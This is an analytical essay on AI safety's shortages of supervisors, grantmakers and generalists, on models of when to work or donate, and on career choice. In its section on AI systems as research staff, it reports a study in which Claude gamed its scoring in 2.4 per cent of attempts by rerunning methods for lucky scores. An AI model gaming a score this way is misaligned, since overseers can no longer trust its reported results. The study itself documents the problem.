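The best sign of a real improvement would be employers hiring several juniors at once and keeping them. Another would be organisations starting to fill research management posts within two or three months, especially with managers from other industries. More fellowship places would not be a sign of improvement, because they add to the number of people who need supervision.

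### Grantmakers

Funders have lacked grantmakers for longer than the 2026 appeals suggest. Żurek cites a 2023 post by Asya Bergal about the Long-Term Future Fund's limited capacity at a time when money was also scarce. When Coefficient offered Mendel his job in late 2024, it told him he was the only candidate left and that nobody else would get an offer if he refused. It expected similar trouble hiring a year later and again in the spring of 2026.

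Mendel explained that Coefficient wanted people who could succeed as researchers, and that most of them would rather do research. Someone who had sent Coefficient a list of about ten possible candidates replied that many of them did not want to leave their jobs but would be interested in making grants part-time. So Coefficient could find some of the grantmakers it lacks by offering part-time work.

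Funders are already using such people. About 40 part-time "speculators" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can approve quick grants from their own budgets, which total about $20m, according to Manifund, up from $4m when the scheme began. Each full-time employee can also move more money. Mendel's team roughly tripled its staff and its grants in 2025, but in 2026 Coefficient's AI giving was growing much faster than its workforce.

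The shortage of people to judge ordinary proposals could therefore end within a year. Coefficient's need for people who can plan a new organisation and find a founder may last longer, because a part-time judge cannot easily do this work. There is perhaps an even chance that Coefficient will still call staff time its main limit at the end of 2027. Confidence in these forecasts should be low, because most of the evidence comes from one employer, and the Anthropic money could increase that employer's need for staff while its new methods reduce it.

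If Coefficient fills every position in its next large hiring round and rejects people it considers good enough, the shortage is ending. If positions stay empty while well-supported proposals wait for months, the shortage has continued despite the faster procedures.

### Generalists

Generalists will stay scarce for longer if they need to learn a lot about AI safety before they are useful. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written reply, and reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most such roles in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety, who learnt quickly and greatly improved its efficiency. A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand thought instead that newcomers would need a lot of individual mentoring,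 and that people who believed otherwise had low standards.

If a shortage can be ended within weeks, the people needed already exist. The 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had 15 years' experience on average and were making serious efforts to enter the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the field's vocabulary. Employers could drop such questions immediately, but other obstacles are harder to remove. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, commented under *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that success in these roles can be particularly hard to demonstrate.

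The people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* disagreed about whether the problem would go away on its own. Some expected a growing and better-known field to attract more experienced people. Others thought organisations would keep hiring through personal connections, which excludes outsiders however many apply. Referrals can also hide the shortage, because an organisation that fills a post through a friend reports no difficulty until the new hire leaves.

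Well-known employers seem able to hire already. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, according to its chief executive, and plans to reach about 50 within another year. It runs courses and makes grants, so most of these jobs are presumably for generalists.

For ordinary operations and programme jobs, the shortage may well last only a year or two. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff with both long experience and knowledge of the field could stay scarce for three years or more. This is the least certain of the three judgements, because employers disagree about both what they are looking for and how many people have it. The estimate should come down if several organisations hire experienced outsiders and still employ them a year later. If those outsiders struggle despite good support, the sceptical commenter was right, and the field will have to train most of its generalists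 itself.

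## Why the field's needs may differ later

Research supervisors may still be scarce at the end of 2028, but that is weak evidence of what the field will need in 2035 or 2040. As a risk comes closer, people learn more about it and find tasks that nobody had planned for. Money and the number of capable people also grow at different speeds, so the balance between them can shift even if the tasks stay the same. And some work has to wait until the danger is near, because nobody can test a safety measure on an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

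### Ord's reasons for working earlier or later

The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument before the dispute over talent gaps began. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how much the value of a year's work depends on when someone does it.

Ord's main reason for working later was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. He imagined a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, and who might then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would solve her problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

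Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if not. A movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it notices in its second year than in its twentieth. Self-improvement is also more valuable early, since someone who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than someone who gets it at 50. Ord counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep, including those that make an organisation less likely to collapse.

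Recruitment can be the most valuable work. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits go on to recruit others. This multiplying effect ends once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He also warned that very fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more fragile.

Ord's last reason for starting early was that some work has to happen in sequence. Builders cannot build the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, and a long chain of discoveries may be just as hard to speed up. He was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

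Ord concluded that the best career advice might change over the coming decades. At first people should mostly recruit others and work out the field's direction, then build up flexible resources such as money and political influence, and only later do specialist technical work. Flexible resources depend less on foresight because their owner can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Ord still wanted some early research, but mainly because it would show which risks were credible and attract other researchers.

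One reader thought this understated the value of research, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract those who like talking about it. A movement that postpones the real work might also disband before getting to it.

The field's needs have changed over time, as Ord claimed, but so far they haven't neatly followed the order he described. Employers could use almost any capable person in 2016, wanted specialists and managers by 2020, and were short of generalists in 2026.

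Another reader of Ord's essay pointed out that if most safety research was going to happen more than 20 years from now, people working today would account for a larger share of the total if AI arrived in ten years. Someone replied that this gains nothing, because doing the easy work first just leaves the harder work to others. That reply is right if the later researchers start before AI arrives, but otherwise nobody else will be there to do the easy work.

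### Cotton-Barratt's model

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this possibility. It compares work that would help if AI of roughly human level came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after.

The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that solving it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt argued that, given this uncertainty, each doubling of the total work should add about the same amount to the chance of success. The chance then rises with the logarithm of x, the total work people do before they need the solution, so one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/x. Suppose people will put in 1,000 researcher-years if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes later. An extra researcher-year then adds ten times as much to the chance of success if AI comes soon.

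Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave him estimates of the quantities he needed.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI comes soon, divided by probability that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well today's work fits the problem if AI comes soon, divided by how well it fits if AI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on the problem if AI comes later, divided by total work if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
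| Past work aimed at later AI, divided by past work aimed at AI soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3. By this calculation, an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable as one aimed at AI arriving later, even though the respondents thought AI was more than four times as likely to arrive later.

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't lead to more work in future, whereas Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that it does. In this model, work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who adds 1 per cent to it today leaves it 1 per cent larger permanently. If h is the work done so far, g its growth rate and T the number of years left, the total will be h times e^(gT), and its logarithm is ln h + gT. An extra unit of work now raises the logarithm by about 1/h, however large T is, so only the probabilities and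 the amount of past work matter. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two, and he took the results as weak evidence that people should pay more attention to the early case. He suspected that they avoided it because they would look foolish if they spent 20 years on a scenario that never happened. The estimates vary too widely to support a firm conclusion. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with their highest.

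The model is more useful for showing that the people a field needs can depend on when the risk arrives. If advanced AI arrives early, the field needs researchers who can start now, but if it arrives late, recruiters and teachers are more valuable. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an EA Forum post, makes a similar point about other dangers. If climate change does great harm within ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming, so preparing for it takes different work. Employers who say what they need over the next year are therefore describing only part of what the field may need.

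### Investing money to give later

Nearsightedness is much less of a problem for money, because its owner can decide later what to spend it on. The economist Philip Trammell took this idea much further than Ord had. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on "patient philanthropy" (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he said donors should seriously consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime.

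American shares returned over 7 per cent a year after inflation for a century. At that rate, money roughly doubles every ten years and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred. But doing good may also become more expensive, so the benefit of investing money to give later depends on the gap between the two rates.

Trammell expected investment returns to keep outpacing the rise in the cost of helping people, because most people are impatient. If helping someone costs 4 per cent more next year than this year, savers who cared equally about both years would accept 4 per cent interest. But most savers prefer to have things now, so they demand more, say 6 per cent. A donor who doesn't share that preference can invest and do about 2 per cent more good for each year they wait. Over a century, that comes to nearly seven times as much good.

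Another of his reasons for patience was that later donors will know more, just as today's donors know about malaria nets while donors 200 years ago did not know about germs. He also argued that it would be a coincidence if the present were the best time in history to spend.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two donors with fixed budgets who support the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient donor pays for everything later. A donor may therefore hold money back because others are already spending quickly, so unspent money doesn't always mean that people are scarce.

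In the 2020 interview, Trammell also called the movement's shortage of people relative to money a "temporary imbalance". He expected donors to turn their money into hours of work, after which extra money would be very useful again and earning to give would look better. Money did become scarce two years later, but because a donor went bankrupt, not because donors had succeeded in spending their money.

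A fund that waits for centuries may lose its money or its purpose. Trammell's example was the waqf, a kind of Islamic charitable trust. As he remembered the figures, waqfs came to own well over a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, and many served their founders' aims for a long time before governments seized their property or the First World War ended them.

Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, raised a problem closer to AI safety, which is that waiting can backfire if donors mainly need workers whose pay rises unusually fast. Trammell agreed that donors should then spend while the work is cheap. Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, doubted that research costs had been rising fast enough for this to matter.

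*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) begins one objection with a $10bn gift to poor people, who invest it themselves at 7 per cent a year. If they can invest without the donor's help, and most would rather spend the money now, a donor who delays giving needs a good reason to overrule them. The objection is fair for a charity that hands out cash but weak for research, which has no recipients in the same sense.

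*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* gives a different reply, which applies directly to existential risk. It points out that Trammell's argument favours investing over spending, and that investing means anything that leaves people with more resources later. A grant that trains ten supervisors may increase those resources more than buying shares would.

Trammell thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that within five years he would wish he had recommended less saving.

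### A year of work does not keep

Labour can't be saved for later the way money can. A donor who gives nothing in 2027 can give more in 2028, but a researcher who does nothing useful in 2027 has lost the year. As Wiblin and colleagues discussed with Trammell, a person also can't build up skills for 300 years, and those skills are lost when the person dies.

Spending a year on teaching is the closest anyone can come to saving that year's work for later. Suppose the field has 50 supervisors and will need 200 in six years. If each of them trains one successor every three years, there will be 100 after three years and 200 after six. If they spend the first three years on their own research instead, there will be only 100 after six. Money that donors saved in the meantime can't close the gap in time, because training more supervisors would take another three years. Trammell also said that a time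 might come when some skill was in great demand and it was too late to turn money into people who had it.

Trained people are harder to redirect than money. A fund can quickly switch from one line of research to another, but someone who has spent eight years on one type of AI model may have to start again if companies stop using it.

### AI systems as research staff

All of this assumes that it takes years to turn money into research. If AI systems could do the research, a donor could buy computing time and have the work within days. In 2026, two groups tested how far this was possible and got very different results with the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

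In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude ten known faults of AI models to fix, including deception, flattering the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy searched the literature, proposed a way of retraining a small open model, and ran the training for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public tests and posted the score where the other copies could see it. The score was zero unless the model improved on every test, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Claude was not allowed to train the small model to copy a stronger model's answers.

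The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test Claude had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues gave Claude a human idea to start from in another 30 runs, and Claude did no better than in 30 runs without one.

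The human researchers cost $150 an hour, while each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips. Five copies running for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the comparison favours Claude, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct contest, and that stronger researchers with more time might have done better. Two of the three authors also have ties to Anthropic, which sells Claude.

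Claude cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods reported as results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection could be more dangerous.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude on tasks with no score to improve. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Claude had six days, $3,000 of its own computing credit, further credit for experiments and full use of the internet to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers.

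Claude did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like the human researchers' but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats to its findings instead of changing the research, and in dozens of rounds it never got its own reviewer to accept the paper. It finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

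The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample was also only two papers. But nearly all the same faults appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They planned further tests with newer models, so their results describe mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit.

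The two studies are compatible because they set different kinds of task. Chen and colleagues' tasks came with tests that people had already built, and Claude only had to raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude decide what evidence would answer the question and whether it had found any. Computing power could already replace a good deal of labour on the first kind of task, but much less on the second.

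Automating coding and experiments could make experienced researchers scarcer for a while. Suppose a project takes someone 100 days, 80 for coding and experiments and 20 for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the 80 days' work, that person can finish five projects in the time one used to take. This makes people with good judgement more valuable and those who can only run experiments less so. That roughly matches employers' prediction that there would be fewer junior technical posts.

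If AI can also do the other 20 days of work, the number of researchers would no longer limit how much research gets done, and every extra dollar would buy more of it. The field would then be short of money, even if donors were giving far more than in 2026. Each project could also cost more. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to show up only when AI systems work for days at a time, and each experiment on those faults would cost much more than half an hour on one chip.

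AI companies already intend to use AI to make AI safe. Wiblin discussed this plan in February 2026 with Ajeya Cotra, who made grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving before moving to METR. If the companies follow the plan, safety work may suddenly need computing power, in the same few years as the danger from AI arises.

### Short timelines and the case for waiting

When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Forecasts in 2026 range from before 2030 to about the middle of the century. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven of ten people expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever the best human experts can, by 2030. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. These two answers are hard to reconcile, so some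 of the panel may have had a weaker definition of artificial general intelligence in mind.

Short timelines remove much of the benefit of growing the field. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of work to train someone who then needs two more years to become useful. If the danger is 20 years away, the field gains 17 years of work in return. If the danger is four years away, the field gains only one year, which just replaces the year the researcher gave up.

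Cotton-Barratt's results also change if AI within 20 years is as likely as AI in the 50 years after that. The first ratio in his table becomes 1. With his other median estimates unchanged, work aimed at AI soon is then 15 times as valuable as work aimed at later AI in the first model and three times as valuable in the second, so the two models no longer give conflicting results. But those other estimates date from 2015, and the amount of past work in particular has changed a great deal since.

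Trammell accepted in 2020 that if transformative AI was coming soon, donors had an important and brief opportunity to spend. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, written when FTX was still a large funder, also concluded that donors should probably be spending more.

In 2026, William MacAskill argued that short timelines were a reason to save. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about unfinished research, he and Tom Davidson discussed investments that might grow 10 to 100 times in value as AI advances. They considered the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that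 a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their money before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30 to 50 per cent was more sensible.

Its main reason was that other future donors already hold shares in AI companies. In its example, someone who gives $1bn now supplies half of that year's funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold to $10bn, the $100bn a year that others would otherwise be giving by then also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share is about 1 per cent of the total.

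The $100bn figure is invented and is over 50 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026, but the argument also holds for lower figures. If the good that money does rises with the logarithm of total funding, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, a donor gains by waiting only if their money grows faster than everyone else's giving. If the $1bn became $10bn while other people's giving rose from $1bn to $20bn a year, the delayed gift would do a little under 60 per cent as much good as the early one. This calculation leaves out any change in how useful the available projects are, which is where MacAskill expects much of the gain to come from.

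Manifund also argued that new organisations need years to work out what they are doing and earn trust, and that donors need practice at giving. MacAskill agreed that donors should pay now for things that would help them give well later. Manifund thought most ordinary grants already served that purpose. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it distributes donations and suggested giving $100m to its own programme.

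MacAskill's plan relies on AI that can fully replace human staff, including the people who decide what is worth funding. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the engineering skill for that but not the judgement. If AI still lacks that judgement when donors start to spend their savings, the donors will need experienced people to direct the work, and it will be too late to train them.

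## Choosing a career when demand may change

Appeals for staff describe what employers lack today, but a career choice should depend on how useful someone would be in a role during the years they would hold it.

### Two roles over ten years

In a hypothetical example, role A is worth 100 units a year today. Sixty of those units are a shortage premium, the value a worker adds only because so few others can do the job. The premium halves every two years as more people qualify, and the other 40 units are permanent. Role B is worth a steady 55 units a year.

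After t years, role A produces 40 + 60 × 2^(−t/2) units of good a year, while role B produces a constant 55. Working in A from year s to year e produces 40(e − s) + 173 × (2^(−s/2) − 2^(−e/2)) units in total, where 173 is approximately 60 × 2/ln 2. Over the next ten years, someone who is ready today would produce 400 + 168 = 568 units in A and 550 in B. Someone who needs three years of training for either role would work for only seven of those years, producing 280 + 56 = 336 units in A and 385 in B. The first person should therefore take A, and the second should train for B.

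The result depends on how quickly the premium shrinks.

| Time for the premium to halve | Ready today: A | Ready today: B | Three years' training: A | Three years' training: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 486 | 550 | 291 | 385 |
| 2 years | 568 | 550 | 336 | 385 |
| 3 years | 634 | 550 | 384 | 385 |
| 4 years | 685 | 550 | 425 | 385 |

Someone who still has to train does better in A only if the premium takes more than about three years to halve. Nobody can estimate the halving time precisely. At best, people can use the signs that a shortage will persist to tell one that will end in a year or two from one that will last much longer.

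The length of the career matters too. With a two-year half-life, A is worth less per year than B after the first four years. Someone ready today does 343 units in A and 275 in B over five years, but 973 in A and 1,100 in B over 20 years. A present shortage therefore gives someone near retirement, or someone who expects AI to do the work within five years, a better reason to take a job than it gives a 25-year-old who hopes to stay in it.

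People can also change jobs. Four years in A followed by six in B come to 620 units, 52 more than staying in A. But if the move means a year without useful work, the total drops to 565, slightly less than staying. Before taking a scarce role, it is worth finding out what people who left it did next.

Slow hiring reduces the value of the scarce role most. If both jobs take six months to get, A loses its most valuable half-year, and the ten-year totals become 520 for A and 522.5 for B.

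With a four-year half-life, A is the better choice for someone who has to train, but some people never get a job in it. If those who fail to get in do other work worth 20 units a year, and a job in B is certain, training for A is better only if the chance of getting in is at least 86 per cent. Even MATS reports that only 80 per cent of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety.

### Fit and career capital

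Small differences in ability can outweigh all this. In the original example, a trainee who would be 15 per cent better than average in A and average in B would do about the same amount of good in either. People can often learn more about their own fit from a few months of trial projects than about the job market five years from now.

Career capital is worth more when it is useful in several roles. Suppose that in three years the premium in A is equally likely to have stayed at 60 units or vanished. Training only for A then leads to work worth 70 units a year on average (100 with the premium, 40 without), and training only for B leads to 55. Someone trained for both can wait and take the better job, which averages 77.5 units. Broader training is still the better choice even if it makes them nearly 10 per cent worse at both jobs.

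People can easily put too much weight on flexibility. In *Doing good together*, the charity 80,000 Hours admits that its promotion of "flexible career capital" encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts on urgent problems. It also softened this advice in its career guide, which, according to *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours career guide*, stopped calling it a mistake not to acquire transferable career capital and focused on "getting good at something that's useful".

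These two aims are compatible if the skill is specific but useful to many employers. An information security engineer can work for an AI company, a government or a bank, whereas someone who has learnt only how one small funder likes its applications depends on that funder.

### Comparative advantage

People who share a goal can do more by dividing the work between them. The 80,000 Hours article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates this by comparing how much good two hypothetical people would each do in two roles.

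| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. If each role has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, which gives 8 units. Swapping their roles gives 6. Dave is worse at research than Carlie is, and worse at it than he is at outreach, but research is still his comparative advantage because moving from outreach to research loses 3 units for him and would lose 5 for her.

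This only works if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave insists on outreach, a second person there adds nothing, so Carlie does more good in research.

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and his colleague Matt were both considering whether to run the charity or earn money to fund it. They decided that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. The comparison was easy because they knew each other and were choosing between the same two jobs, whereas most applicants don't know who else is applying.

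80,000 Hours suggests that applicants ask the hiring manager how much more good they would do than the next-best candidate, and what that candidate would do if not hired. The second question matters because of replaceability, since hiring one applicant leaves the other free to do different work. The manager may not know, or may not want to discuss other applicants. 80,000 Hours advises people to start with the job where they would do the most good before taking others into account, and to move away from it only as far as the evidence about others justifies.

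It also warns against judging your skills by comparison with your friends. Someone whose friends are all superb programmers may dismiss their own programming ability, even though employers struggle to find it. An unusual background can be a better clue. Greg Lewis chose to work on pandemic risks partly because he had qualified as a doctor, which few other researchers in effective altruism had done.

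### Direct work or earning to give

In another example from 80,000 Hours, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units in direct work or earns $4 to donate, while a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. The best arrangement is for all the Daves to earn to give, because their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earned to give instead, their $80 would pay for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who would produce only 60 units in total.

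If a large donor gives $60, that covers the Carlies, and half of the Daves can switch to direct work while the other half pay for them. The total rises to 105. If the donor gives $120, every Dave should switch to direct work. But if the donor then goes bankrupt, as Bankman-Fried did, nobody has any income, and all 60 must stop direct work until some find paid jobs. So if people in a field expect its funding to fluctuate, they have a reason to keep some members in well-paid jobs even when money is plentiful.

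80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests that someone who could donate $30,000 a year ask an organisation directly whether it would prefer the money or their work. The answer may be unreliable if the organisation is trying to be polite, and a beginner has little idea how good they will eventually be at either the work or earning money to donate.

Jeff Kaufman donated part of his salary as a Google engineer until he left in 2022, and he now works on detecting new pathogens. 80,000 Hours illustrates his donations with a salary of $250,000. Half of that would pay nearly two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. But 80,000 Hours notes that there may have been no good chief executive in need of the money. Kaufman expects most of his impact to come from his present work.

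80,000 Hours thinks earning to give is most worth considering for people who suit a high-paying job, have no equally good direct option, are unsure which problem matters most, or care about a cause that is short of money. But people's intentions to give can fade when their colleagues don't give, so it recommends a public pledge. It also tells readers not to take harmful jobs in order to donate. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* dates the last update of its earning-to-give article to March 2023, before the large growth in AI safety funding.

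### Donors who are independent

The strongest current case for earning to give in AI safety is that some work needs donors with no ties to AI companies. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works in AI safety communications, policy and field-building, gives the example of METR, which tests AI models and cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Independent donors can fund such evaluators without damaging the evaluators' credibility.

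Political work has a similar problem. In the United States, charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying. Other nonprofits can lobby without that limit, but gifts to them are not deductible, and large funders will probably avoid such grants, according to the essay. American law also caps what one person can give directly to a candidate's campaign, at $7,000 according to the essay, so a campaign may gain more from many small donors than from one billionaire.

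Some research groups also depend on private donors, including Forethought, which produced MacAskill's podcast on saving for an intelligence explosion. The appeal *Forethought has room for more funding* reports that Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed the group and were recommending it to donors, but that its existing private donors couldn't easily fill the gap.

Small donors may also know about projects that large funders overlook. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) advises people to give where they have local knowledge, especially to work that does not fit a big donor's criteria. Manifund's reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that then got no grant. Someone giving $60,000 a year could have funded two of typical size, though choosing the right two is hard.

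The essay's claim that independent donors can have "orders of magnitude more impact" than large grantmakers is much less convincing. It offers no calculation, and its author has low confidence about the amounts. The essay makes a better argument for giving before the new AI fortunes reach charities, which could begin in 2027. But that argument applies to people who already have money, and a student who needs eight years to reach a high salary will start giving long after 2027. For the student, independence is a better reason to earn to give than speed, because evaluators will still need donors without ties to AI companies.

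### When everyone follows the same advice

Good career advice can become wrong if too many people take it. In the two-role example, a premium that halves every four years makes A the better choice for someone with three years of training ahead. If an adviser says so publicly, and so many people follow the advice that the premium halves in two years instead, each of them does 336 units in A when they could have done 385 in B. This resembles Freeman's cobweb, with published advice in place of high starting salaries.

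AI safety is small enough for this to happen quickly. 80,000 Hours aimed its career guide at the roughly 100,000 young adults most likely to have high-impact careers in the English-speaking world. McAleese's count implies about 280 new jobs a year in AI safety. If three in every thousand of those young adults chose the field in the same year, about 300 people would be entering it for those 280 jobs, some of which need ten years' experience.

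*Doing good together* proposes a "portfolio approach". Members of a community list the best opportunities open to all of them, work out how many people each needs, and then consider which gap they could best fill themselves. Someone with a medical background, for example, might work on pandemics even if they think AI is the greater danger, because few others could take their place.

80,000 Hours suggests a rough way for a community that agrees on its priorities to divide its people. About 40 per cent would work in the most effective area and 23 per cent in the next one or two. Another 12 per cent would research which problems matter most, 15 per cent would spread out over neglected areas that might become important, and 10 per cent would work where success is likely. It warns that any of these figures could easily move by ten percentage points or more.

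The approach fails if people don't know what others are doing, because two hundred of them could notice the same gap and all decide to fill it. 80,000 Hours calls real communities only partly responsive, since members disagree about priorities and many won't change jobs. Its advice to specialise is also risky when demand shifts, because a specialist in the wrong subject has more to lose than a generalist.

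Better information about the job market would help people choose a career. In its article on comparative advantage, 80,000 Hours said it planned to ask employers which shortages they expected to last five years. AI safety fellowships could also publish how many people they will train in the coming year, for which jobs, and how many of last year's fellows found such jobs.

Advisers can also give different people different advice, but this is hard to do in public. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the EA Forum, describes what happened when 80,000 Hours tried to correct the belief that effective altruism was mainly about earning to give. Some readers who had never held that belief concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, although 80,000 Hours thought it was the best option for a substantial number of people.

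### Career advice in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence. If its readers respond, more people will apply for AI safety jobs, whether or not employers create more of them. The charity also has a stake in the field, since Coefficient Giving was its largest funder in 2023.

Todd's updated career guide, which Penguin is publishing, has a new chapter on which skills will be most valuable as AI advances. Todd says in *I'm publishing a book* that he also revised the advice on career capital and job hunting because the job market might soon look very different.

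In May 2026 he discussed three scenarios with Zershaaneh Qureshi on an 80,000 Hours podcast, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can do far more in the next three years than a new graduate can, so the official has more reason to act now and the graduate has more reason to build skills. This approach is sounder than one rule for everybody, and it spreads people's efforts over different years.

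People who have tried to enter the field give less encouraging accounts. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, an applicant asked whether the real plan was for a few people to get paid jobs while the rest donated, volunteered or did research in their spare time. The applicant wrote that this might be pragmatic, but that organisations should then say so plainly. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied in February 2026 that competition was fierce at the movement's organisations but that there were many useful jobs elsewhere.

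Competition varies a good deal between jobs. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, someone from 80,000 Hours recalls about 500 applicants in one hiring round for an adviser, but expects that many useful jobs elsewhere get few or no applications from EA Forum readers. The same person would not discourage people who doubt their chances, because applicants are bad at judging their own suitability.

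Experienced people have struggled too. Of 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 about their attempts to join AI safety, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Seven felt they could not keep investing in the career change, while three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Five had started building something of their own. Most of the 18 volunteered after reading an article about problems with hiring, so people who found a job easily are probably missing from the sample. Even so, their experience is a good reason not to resign before getting an offer.

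Rejection can still be informative. A commenter on *Thank you for your time*, a post about job seekers' experiences, asked Charity Entrepreneurship for feedback and learnt that they had not seemed creative enough to found a charity. The commenter gave up on the idea with relief and thought this had helped them find a job sooner.

### Steps for three kinds of people

A student should begin by comparing roles as if today's shortages had ended, because they may well have done so before the student qualifies.

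1. Choose a skill that at least two kinds of employer would pay for, such as an AI company and a government.
2. Try the work for a few weeks, through a course or a small project, before committing to years of training.
3. Find out how many people are already training for the same job and what happened to last year's group.
4. Apply for real jobs before the training ends, and decide in advance how many rejections would justify a change of plan.

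A mid-career professional may be able to start within months, so current shortages matter more to them. They should look first for posts that need what they already do well, such as managing a team or running an office, and apply while still employed. Asking early how long hiring will take, and whether the employer has other finalists it would be happy to hire, helps. Someone who hears nothing useful after six months could try employers outside the field's own nonprofits, or keep their present job and donate. They should also check whether they could return to their old profession after two years away.

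A high earner can ask two or three organisations whether they would prefer a new colleague or a donation of a specific, realistic size. If the organisations prefer a colleague, the high earner can apply while keeping their current job. If they prefer the money, it will probably do most good where the largest funders can't or won't give, for example at an evaluator that must stay independent of AI companies. A donation from an employee of one of those companies would not provide that independence, so they would do better to look for other gaps. Either way, it makes sense to save enough to live on a nonprofit salary for a while, and to ask the organisations again every year.
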